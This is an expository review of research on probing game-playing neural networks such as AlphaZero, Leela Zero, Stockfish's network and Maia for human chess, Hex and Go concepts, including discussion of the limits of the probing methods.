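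Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how well a probe can do with such a substitute. They trained a probe to recognise horses, for instance, and collected pictures in which it wrongly detected one. They then trained a second probe to detect these false alarms. Although it was never given a picture of a horse as an example, it recognised horses nearly as well as the first probe. Averaged over all 148 concepts, the second probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The directions that the two probes found in the space of activations were also more similar (0.62, where 1 means identical) than those for sinks and toilets (0.44).

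The ordinary probes had only 50 pictures of each concept to learn from, while McGrath's had about a thousand times as many. More data helps if the layer encodes the concept itself and the probe can learn to use it instead of the substitute, but not if the layer encodes only the substitute. The best check is to collect positions in which the concept and the substitute differ, such as those with an exposed king but no queens, or a safe king with queens still on the board. A probe that fails on these was probably detecting queens, though one that passes might still be relying on some other untested property.

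### What a low score can mean

In its summary of earlier research, *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence that a concept is absent. The simplest explanation for a low score is that the network doesn't compute the concept, but there are several other possibilities.

The network may spread the concept over many units, which the sparsity penalty discourages the probe from using. McGrath and colleagues imagine a group of 64 units, one per square, in which a unit is active when its square contains an opposing queen that the player can capture. All the information is there, but the probe may ignore squares where this seldom happens. In a simplified case where an active unit outputs 1, the concept is also 1 and b is zero, the best weight for a square is

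w = 1 − λ/(2p)

where p is the share of positions in which that unit is active. If p is below λ/2, the best weight is zero. With λ = 0.01, the probe would ignore every square on which a queen can be captured in fewer than one position in 200. If that were true of every square, the probe would miss the concept entirely.

The network may also encode the concept in a way that no weighted sum can recover. AlphaZero's input represents the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a layer might encode that player's advantage as m, and the side to move as t (+1 for White and −1 for Black). White's advantage is then the product t × m, so a linear probe for it could fail even though a probe for m would be perfect. Something similar happened with a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025)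 recounts that linear probes for the state of the board had high error rates until researchers used them to detect whether a disc belonged to the player to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested probes on information they knew was present. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore have retained nearly everything, including whether White had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on these numbers became worse at detecting the queen, while a neural-network probe more accurately reflected the information they contained. AlphaZero's layers are far larger and needn't compress information as much, so linear probes may miss less there.

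After a low score, it is sensible to try a slightly more powerful probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one linear probe got 56.0%, and a probe with a hidden layer did no better (52.5%). This suggests that the linear probe's restriction to weighted sums did not cause its low score.

Finally, the network may weight the parts of a concept differently from Stockfish, which could be why McGrath's probes predicted Stockfish's "threats" score relatively poorly. Suppose there are two kinds of threat, a and b, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Stockfish's score is 3a + b, while the network's is a + 3b. If a layer encodes a and b separately, the probe can give them weights of 3 and 1, and r² is 1. If the layer contains only the network's total, the best possible r² is 0.36. The difference in weights therefore lowers r² only if the probe can no longer easily read the two threats separately.

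To find out why the overall score was low, McGrath and colleagues tested more specific yes/no concepts, such as whether a queen can be captured or whether checkmate is threatened. Their probes predicted these well, so the network computes at least some threats. The researchers could not tell whether the low score came from different values or from information that was spread out or encoded non-linearly.

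### The pinned queen

One can separate a concept from its correlates by changing only that concept and seeing how the network responds. McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to explain why this is so difficult in chess. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e3, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between them are empty. The rook can capture the queen. Moving the queen to d3 removes this possibility but also puts White in check. If the network then chooses a different move, either change could be the reason.

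The researcher could instead put a black pawn on e5 to block the rook. This avoids the check but changes the material, the pawn structure and the rook's mobility. Chess concepts all describe the same few pieces, so changing one concept usually changes others.

Another option is to change the activations from which the probe predicts that the queen can be captured, without changing the board. This tests whether the network uses that information. But as McGrath's team points out, the change may produce a combination of activations that no real position would cause, and the later layers may then produce meaningless results. A strange move could therefore mean that the network uses the concept or only that the change disrupted the network.

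### Readable, used and sufficient

A well-controlled probe can show that a concept is readable from a network, but not that the concept is important to it. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's evaluation network without any positions in which only one side had the bishop pair, and others without positions in which only one side had a pair of knights. Over 9,000 games against the normal version, removing the bishop-pair positions lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo points, while removing the knight-pair positions lowered it by only 10.0. Yet probes on the normal network had predicted the two concepts almost equally well. Probes could also read the knight-pair concept about as well from the version trained without any examples of it. The study covers only six concepts, and removing positions may deprive a network of other knowledge too, but the results show that a high probe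 score is a poor guide to how much a concept contributes to good play.

Stronger evidence would show that the network uses the concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a system represents something. One is that the system uses the information to perform its task. Another is that the activations can be wrong about it, although the article rejects this as a requirement. Such errors could still help show that a chess network uses a concept. For example, a layer's activations might indicate that there was no threat of mate when there was one. If the network then ignored the threat, its move would have followed the activations rather than the actual position. Researchers can also look at play alone. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) sets up positions in the game Hex that the program can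 win only by playing the moves a concept requires, but does not treat success as proof that the program has the concept.

Explaining a move takes more than showing that the network uses a concept, because a network might use king safety but base most of its decision on something else. The concepts in the explanation should together be enough to recover what the network does. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures this by training a small neural network to reproduce a model's predictions from the concepts' values alone. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove that, for automatically discovered concepts, the error in recovering the model's outputs has an upper limit that depends on how accurately the concepts reconstruct the activations of the layer where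 they were found.

However, a set of concepts can be sufficient to determine a network's output without explaining it. The 768 facts about which piece stands on which square can all be stated in plain language, and together with castling rights and the other inputs they completely determine AlphaZero's output. But they don't explain why the queen goes to c1, because they leave out how the network gets from the facts to the move. To explain the move, the concepts must be ones the network uses, and the step from them to the move must be short enough for a person to follow.

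## Which human chess concepts did AlphaZero acquire on its own?

McGrath and colleagues found that, by the end of AlphaZero's training, simple probes could determine from its network whether a queen could be captured, whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and roughly how Stockfish would score the position. The probes were less accurate at predicting Stockfish's score for threats and failed on many concepts involving pawns. The researchers also examined how far the network's predictions follow human concepts and compared AlphaZero's progress with the history of human chess.

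### Probing a million steps of training

The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, slightly longer than the original version was trained. In each step, the program adjusted its parameters using 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million positions of self-play. Every 1,000 steps, it started generating games with the updated network. The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, starting with its initial random parameters. For every concept, they fitted a new sparse linear probe to each layer of each checkpoint.

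All the probes used positions from the same archive of human games. If the researchers had used AlphaZero's own games, the positions would have changed as the program improved, and a rising score might only have meant the concept had become easier to predict in the newer positions. The drawback is that a probe that works on positions from human games may do worse on those AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

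McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, already an old version of the engine, so that they could relate their results to *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan's 2019 book about AlphaZero's style. Few other fields have so many concepts available as code. In *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a reader who was otherwise encouraged by the study worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can reliably code the concepts.

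### Reading a what-when-where plot

The scores appear in "what-when-where plots", one for each concept (what). One axis is the training step (when) and the other is the layer (where). Each point shows how well a probe predicted the concept from that layer at that step. Two edges of each plot serve as controls, since layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network.

Stockfish's total score combines all the engine's handcrafted features into a single number. The probes' r² for this score is very low early in training, begins to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levels off at about 128,000. In a trained network, r² also rises from layer to layer until about layer 10, then stays roughly the same. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² is above 0.75 after ten layers, which means the probe's typical error is less than half the standard deviation of Stockfish's scores.

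McGrath and colleagues found this accuracy surprising, but the total score is not the best evidence of human concepts. It measures who stands better, which any strong program has to estimate. Two good estimates will agree on most positions even if one program arrives at them through king safety and pawn structure and the other through something no player would recognise. The more specific concepts are a better test, and they gave mixed results:

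| Concept | Probe scores in the trained network |
|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | Rise over the first layers |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | Rise over the first layers to a high level |
| The opponent could checkmate the player in one move | High, and rise through the whole network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Relatively low; peak early, then fall |
| Stockfish's score for material | Peak early, then fall |
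| Stockfish's score for imbalance | Peak early, then fall |
| With one bishop each, the difference in pawns that the enemy bishop can't attack | Low even at their peak |

Many of the concepts that probes can detect in the trained network start to become detectable at about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training. The researchers found similar patterns when they probed a network from a second training run, which started with different random parameters, so the results are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

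The probes also needed only a small fraction of the 16,384 units in each layer, so their ability to predict concepts is unlikely to come from having so many units to choose from. McGrath and colleagues infer that parts of the network specialise in functions that match human concepts to some degree. This inference assumes that a network represents a concept if a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict it.

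### Threats of mate and looking ahead

A mate threat depends on what the opponent could do, even though it is the player's turn to move. Because the probes predicted mate threats well, the network's activations must reflect the opponent's possible moves as well as the player's own. In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learned to look at least one move ahead instead of leaving this entirely to the search.

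Training rewards the policy for matching the search's move probabilities, and the search lowers the probability of a move that allows mate. Detecting mate threats therefore helps the network match these probabilities.

However, a network could detect a threat without working out the position after the opponent's move. Suppose White's king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, no white piece guards the back rank, and a black rook stands on an open file. A network could recognise this arrangement as dangerous, as a player does at a glance. McGrath and colleagues are more cautious in the journal version than in the preprint, writing only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

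The researchers left out the search, so any looking ahead they found happens inside the network. We can therefore infer little from the result about how the complete program handles threats several moves deep, because it relies mainly on search for those.

### Twelve positions with a black queen to take

No probe predicted Stockfish's total score perfectly. McGrath and colleagues calculated the squared error of the probe for layer 10 of the fully trained network on every test position, then examined the positions above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 out of 30,000. In twelve of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen.

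The researchers' explanation is that the two programs' evaluation functions have to handle different kinds of positions. When Stockfish's search reaches an exchange of pieces, it continues until the exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands.

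Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and a white rook can recapture. White is nine points behind by piece count, so Stockfish's function would return a large deficit, but the recapture will make the material level. A network that has to forecast the result without further calculation does better if it treats the position as roughly level. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's number but could use only what the network computes, so its prediction was too high.

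The probe itself could also explain these errors. Positions where one side is nine points behind are rare, and a fitted weighted sum tends to predict extreme scores as less extreme than they are. The probe would therefore overestimate White's chances in these positions even if the network did not represent that the queen could be captured. The preprint has some evidence against this explanation. McGrath and colleagues mapped the test positions so that those with similar activations lay close together. The outliers tended to lie near one another, and many clusters of positions with extreme scores contained none, so a very low score was not enough to cause a large error.

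The preprint says that in the twelve positions White can take the queen "often without requiring an exchange", while the journal version says White can recapture it as part of an exchange. The explanation fits the journal's description better, since it depends on the search stopping halfway through a trade. McGrath and colleagues say they tried this combination of concept, layer and checkpoint first and did not adjust the cutoff, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by hunting for one. Still, they expect most prediction errors to be simple failures of the probe.

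### Concepts that fade, and concepts that never appear

In a well-trained network, the probes for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores are most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate at later ones. (The imbalance score adjusts the material count for combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in further calculations and then discard it, or re-encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, someone who examined only the last layer, as researchers commonly do, would wrongly conclude that the network had never computed these concepts.

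The decline also depends on how long the network has trained. For imbalance, the later layers become less informative after about 100,000 steps. For threats, McGrath and colleagues note that as AlphaZero gets stronger, its match with Stockfish first improves and then worsens. One would expect this if the network began with something like Stockfish's crude version of a concept and then replaced it with a better one, but a better version that is merely harder for the probe to read would produce the same curve.

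The researchers also tested a simpler concept of material that only counts pieces. Probes could read either side's total at every layer, including the input, and throughout training. They could read the difference between the two totals only after training, and better in later layers. This seems odd, because the difference is just a weighted sum, which a probe should be able to compute from the raw input.

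McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which prevents the probe from using every square on every piece plane, so in the later layers the probe must be relying on a compact measure of who is ahead that the network has computed. Scoring the probes by r² probably contributes too. Each side's total falls by dozens of points as the players exchange pieces, while the difference usually stays small. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the totals and 2 for the difference. A probe whose typical error is one point would get an r² of 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 for the totals but only 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the difference. A probe could therefore do well on the totals with a rough estimate of how many pieces are left, but it would need a more exact count to do well on the difference.

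Stockfish's material score depends on the position as well as on the number of pieces. This score becomes harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers while the simple difference in material becomes clearer, so the network may end up with something closer to a beginner's piece count than to Stockfish's score.

Probes never predicted some other concepts well, and for a few they scored close to zero at every layer and checkpoint. A disproportionate number of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty here as well, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and a probe for a pawn concept may need weights for many squares. The low scores would then be a fault of the probe; otherwise, the network departs from human thinking in an area that strong players consider basic to strategy. A probe with a weaker penalty could help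 decide which explanation is right. The preprint's main figure includes the poorly predicted concept about pawns and bishops, but the journal version replaces it with whether a pawn is pinned to its king, which makes the printed selection look somewhat more favourable.

At the other extreme, probes could predict some concepts almost perfectly at every point in the plot. The probes did just as well on the raw input, so these scores aren't evidence that AlphaZero learned anything.

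Most plots level off or decline after about layer 10, but the score for the mate threat continues to rise. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either selecting a move or computing features outside their list of concepts.

### What the forecasts depend on

A probe score doesn't reveal whether a concept makes any difference to the network's outputs. To get closer to this question, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's forecast v from the concepts alone:

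v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1, as the value head does. Each c is the value of a concept in the position, and the researchers chose the weights w to bring v̂ as close as possible to v over 100,000 positions. The probes work in the opposite direction, predicting concepts from activations.

They began with five concepts, the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If, for example, a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, the forecast would be tanh(0.2) = 0.20 for a player who is a pawn ahead and tanh(1.8) = 0.95 for a player who is a queen ahead. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the piece's value in pawns, which is 9 for the queen in this example. After 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's ratios approached the values that chess players commonly accept, although nobody had given the program those values.

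However, the values reflect chess itself as well as the network. A side that is a queen ahead usually wins, so any program that forecasts results accurately will predict a much better result for a side with an extra queen, whatever it computes along the way. The textbook values are also consistent with the claim by Schut and colleagues that AlphaZero puts less importance on material than people do. The regression measures each piece's value relative to a pawn, and those ratios could be the same for a player who would readily trade material for an attack.

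The researchers ran a second regression on six of Stockfish's broader scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Otherwise, a score with a small numerical range would get a larger weight merely because of its scale.

At the start of training, none of the six weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and did not increase substantially until 32,000, about when the probes could first detect many concepts. Imbalance gained a tiny weight at 32,000 steps, then quickly lost it. This agrees with the what-when-where plots, in which probes could detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last one, which supplies the value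 head.

The order resembles the way people learn chess, since beginners learn what the pieces are worth before they can judge whether a king is safe. But the weights show only that the forecasts vary with the concepts. Space and mobility, for example, tend to go together, and when two concepts overlap, a regression can shift weight from one to the other without predicting much worse. McGrath's team acknowledges that concept-based methods like theirs measure correlation, not causation. They avoided a causal analysis because it would have required assuming a possibly incorrect diagram of what influences what inside the network.

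### A world champion reads the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, looked for the same development in AlphaZero's play. Before seeing the study's other results, he studied games between versions of the program from four points in a single training run. The researchers generated 100 games for each pairing.

| Pairing (training steps) | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
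|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | 100 wins | The later version has a solid grasp of material |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better in imbalanced positions |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version judges much better which attacks will succeed |

The published results for the last pairing add up to only 80 games, so the journal article either omits some games or misprints a number.

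Kramnik found that the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material crudely, misjudging what pieces were worth in complex positions and entering exchanges that lost material. The version from 32,000 steps could exploit this, but it underestimated the next version's attacks, including long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the program could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend against the attack and win with the extra material. Kramnik saw less improvement in quiet positional play and in endgames during this last stage of training.

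Grandmasters think in terms such as king safety, so his use of them is weak evidence about what the network represents. The timing of the improvements he described is more informative. He saw the handling of material improve between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and king safety improve mostly after that. The regression on the value head gave a similar order without using any games between the versions. He also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in all respects than the 32,000-step version, which fits the broad rise in probe scores during that period.

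### Openings in human history and in training

AlphaZero's preferred opening moves changed abruptly at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave roughly equal probabilities to all twenty of White's first moves. It then adopted the two most popular human choices, 1. e4 and 1. d4 (advancing the king's or queen's pawn two squares), within about 30,000 steps. After 1. e4, four of Black's replies that are popular with people (c5, c6, e5 and e6) together had 20% of the probability at the start, which is what they would have if all twenty replies were equally likely. Their share grew to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

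McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts, particularly material and mobility. This order is plausible, since a program needs some measure of what pieces are worth to identify openings that lose them. But a quickly improving network will improve at many things at once, so the fact that these changes happened around the same time doesn't establish that the concepts caused the change in openings.

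Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a report for the website Chess.com, described the program's learning as similar to that of humans "to some extent". The order in which material and king safety became important supports this, but the history of openings doesn't. To compare the two, the researchers measured how varied the choice of first move was, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. If all the probability is on one move, H is 0 bits, and twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H converts the result into an equivalent number of equally likely moves.

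| First moves by White | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps (average of several runs) | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People began with 1. e4 almost exclusively and gradually accepted alternatives, while AlphaZero began by trying every first move and narrowed its choices. Part of this contrast was unavoidable, because an untrained network's choices are already as random as possible and can only become less so. The human records come from relatively expert players and leave out the random moves of beginners. They also combine the choices of many people, whereas each AlphaZero network is a single player. McGrath and colleagues mention these differences and leave open whether the contrast also reflects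 a deeper difference between people and neural networks. They also warn against reading much into AlphaZero's late preference for 1. d4, because self-play consists of quick games with added randomness to encourage exploration.

Separate training runs can also lead to different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. One is 3…a6, which attacks White's bishop with a pawn. The other is 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence, which Kramnik himself championed at the top level after players had long thought it slightly worse. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting parameters and recorded the policy's probabilities after a million steps:

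| Training run | 3…a6 | 3…Nf6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly favoured one of the main replies, two strongly favoured the other, and none divided the probability evenly between them. This even split supports the experts' view that neither reply is clearly better. McGrath and colleagues take the split as further evidence that there are several ways to master chess.

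The self-play loop could explain why each network strongly prefers one reply even though the choice hardly matters. The policy guides the search, and the search's choices train the policy. If two replies lead to equally good results, nothing corrects a small early preference for one of them, and the loop can amplify it. In that case, the reason one network plays 3…a6 would be an accident early in its training, and an explanation could miss this even if it described the position perfectly in human concepts.

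## Do other games and other networks give the same result?

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but they examined only one program playing one game. Other researchers have looked for human concepts in networks that play Hex and Go, in the small network that now evaluates positions for Stockfish, and in networks that imitate human chess players. They mostly found such concepts, but had trouble detecting some that people consider basic.

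### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Stones never move or leave the board, and there are no draws. Black goes first and wins with perfect play.

One of the simplest Hex concepts is the bridge, which consists of two stones of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. Here is a bridge on a 3 × 3 board, with White to move:

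```
W   .   B
  .   x   y
    .   B   .
```

The cells x and y each touch both black stones. If White plays one, Black plays the other, so White can't stop Black from connecting the top to the bottom. Someone who knows the concept can treat the two stones as already connected, without working out the replies each time.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues looked for nine Hex concepts in an AlphaZero-style program trained by self-play on a 9 × 9 board. Seven are patterns that help determine whether a player can connect, such as the bridge. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are empty cells that neither player should bother to fill. The program's network has eight layers of 512 units. Black can always win with perfect play. With a small search, the program won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size.

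The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept. They placed the concept's pattern on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones. They then trained a linear probe on each layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, ran the rearranged boards through the network and trained new probes. These boards contain the same information as the originals, but the network's knowledge of Hex no longer applies to them. The probe's selectivity is the difference in accuracy between the original and rearranged boards, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

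Selectivity was high for most of the connection patterns and lower for dead and captured cells. It was also low for two edge patterns, but for those two the probes did well even on the rearranged boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns can be arranged in so few ways that a probe can learn them without information from the network.

The best layer for detecting a concept depended on the rest of the board. Probes detected patterns that could win immediately, like the bridge above, most easily in the final layers. The middle layers were best when the same patterns were not yet connected to the edges. Networks with two and four layers gave similar results. Lovering's team informally sees the same tendency in McGrath's plots for chess. The final layers may be best for immediate wins because such wins depend on more of the board or directly determine the next move.

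The researchers also tested the program throughout training on positions it could win only by playing the moves a concept required. The program with search began to pass these tests before the policy alone did, and test results began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the program first finds a concept through search and that the network learns it later. This fits how self-play trains the policy. But the test positions are nearly finished games, so a search can find the right reply by playing them out to the end. The result may mean only that calculation came before pattern recognition. The policy's preference for the correct moves also began to grow before the policy could pass the tests.

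By the end of training, the program could use all seven connection patterns to win, but in about a quarter of the tests for dead and captured cells it still made moves that could not affect the result. Its training rewards winning, but not winning quickly. In one position that it had effectively won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. People care about dead cells because filling one wastes a turn, but a wasted turn does not reduce the program's reward once the game is decided.

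The Hex network also learned which cells are next to each other, although its designers had given it the board as a plain list of cells. Adjacency is so basic that players hardly think of it as a concept. Lovering's team compared the first-layer weights for different cells. About three-quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours.

### Predicting what Go commentators say

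Go players place stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Many Go terms are hard to turn into code, such as *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative, and "shape", which refers to how well a group of stones is arranged. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) avoided defining such terms by training probes to predict when human commentators would use them.

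The researchers collected 9,524 full-size Go games with 458,182 comments, which volunteers had written to teach weaker players. They chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments, plus 60 ordinary words as controls. For each word, they trained linear probes on the layers of two networks to predict from the position whether the comment contained that word. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur, while the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play.

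The score is the probability that the probe gives a higher rank to a random position whose comment contains the word than to one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
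| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words, and they were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one with the same design. As in chess, a probe can score highly by detecting a correlated property. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, presumably because it often appears alongside certain Go concepts. Two other high-scoring terms, *fuseki* (the opening) and *joseki* (standard sequences, typically in the corners), are mostly used early in the game, so a probe could partly predict them by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

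Low scores are hard to interpret too, because commentators often leave out obvious threats or discuss things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used code to detect four patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the commentators' terms. Probes detected the coded patterns best in early layers and predicted most of the terms best in later ones. Tomlin's team thinks this suggests that the later layers contain more abstract ideas, like those in the comments.

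The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the words, although only one network had learned from human games. So learning from human games seems to have had little effect on which words a probe could predict. The self-play network had slightly higher scores for most words, but the two networks also received different inputs, which could explain the larger differences, such as the one for *ko*.

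### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Of the four coded patterns, ladders had by far the lowest scores. A ladder begins when Black leaves a white group with a single liberty. White tries to escape by extending the group, which gives it two liberties, and Black takes one of them. As this repeats, the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board until White reaches the edge and loses the whole group. But if another white stone, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the ladder's path, White can connect to it and escape.

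Beginners soon learn to check for a ladder breaker by following the diagonal by eye, but Go programs have had trouble with ladders, and many use separate code to work them out. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's self-taught AlphaGo Zero, has no such code. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) investigated how Leela Zero's 40-layer network judges ladders without search.

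Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. On average, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (averaging the logarithms of the probabilities). To find out which activations caused this difference, she ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. She measured the effect as

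effect = (log p_replaced − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

Each layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers changed only 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9%, which by the formula lowers the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Channel 118 therefore largely determines how the network responds to a breaker.

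Du found that this channel's activations hardly changed when she moved a black stone so that there was no ladder, although the network's choice of move changed completely. The channel must therefore contain only part of what the network needs to judge a ladder. It also works only for ladders that run in one of the four diagonal directions, and similar channels seem to handle the others. The network had to learn each direction separately, even though players think of a ladder as the same idea whichever way it runs.

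Du also noticed channels whose activations looked as if the network were playing out the ladder step by step, but replacing those activations showed they did not cause the behaviour. Information can travel only two points per layer, and the network judged the ladder almost as soon as information about the breaker could reach it. Du concludes that the network probably uses simple rules of thumb instead of an internal search. She could not fully explain how channel 118 gets its values. The 154 layer-channel combinations she identified as important inputs accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

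### Stockfish against its own handcrafted concepts

Stockfish replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a small neural network in version 12, which made it about 80 Elo points stronger. Version 14.1 still contained the old function, so *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) could compare it with the network on the same 100,000 positions.

They used regression to predict the network's evaluation from the thirteen concepts in the handcrafted function, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each concept contributed. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it raises r² when the concepts are added to the regression one at a time, in many different orders.

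| Concept | Contribution to the network's evaluation | Contribution to the handcrafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lower for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| All thirteen concepts | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The totals in the last row should equal the r² of a regression that uses every concept. They do for the handcrafted function, which is the sum of its concepts. For the network, the total is about 0.75, yet Pálsson and Björnsson also report that the concepts explain less than half of the variation in its evaluations. It is unclear which figure is right, but either way the concepts leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

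King safety contributed less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the handcrafted one, and probes inside the network also predicted it relatively poorly. The network still takes the king's safety into account, however. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The handcrafted function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic about whether the attack would succeed. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety better. They base this on its evaluations of positions, and nobody has identified the improved king-safety concept in its activations.

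Probes predicted every concept better from the first layer's output than from the network's input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. The sizes of these changes roughly match the two concepts' importance in the regression.

Stockfish's network was also better than the handcrafted function at recognising forks and mating attacks without looking ahead. McGrath's team had linked AlphaZero's similar abilities to its policy, which learns from search, but Stockfish's network has none. A network can therefore learn to recognise such threats just by learning to evaluate positions.

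### Networks that imitate weak and strong players

If human concepts are useful mainly for predicting what people do, they should appear more clearly in networks that imitate people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first Maia networks, which are based on AlphaZero's design but learn to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They play without search because adding it made the predictions worse. Even a Maia network trained on players rated 1900 correctly predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, which matched the best result for any tested version of Stockfish or Leela at any human level.

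*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applied methods from the AlphaZero research to networks that imitate players of different strengths. Human concepts could be decoded from the networks' activations, and many became easier to decode as the imitated players got stronger. Simple concepts were clearest in early layers, while complex ones emerged in later layers.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Playing Dumb*, which studies Maia-2, a single network that receives the players' ratings as part of its input. They selected over a million positions in which the network blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a higher one. On these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200 and 89.4% at settings from 1800 to 1999. Yet linear probes for 172 concepts averaged about 96% accuracy at every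 setting, and accuracy for a concept typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the eleven settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

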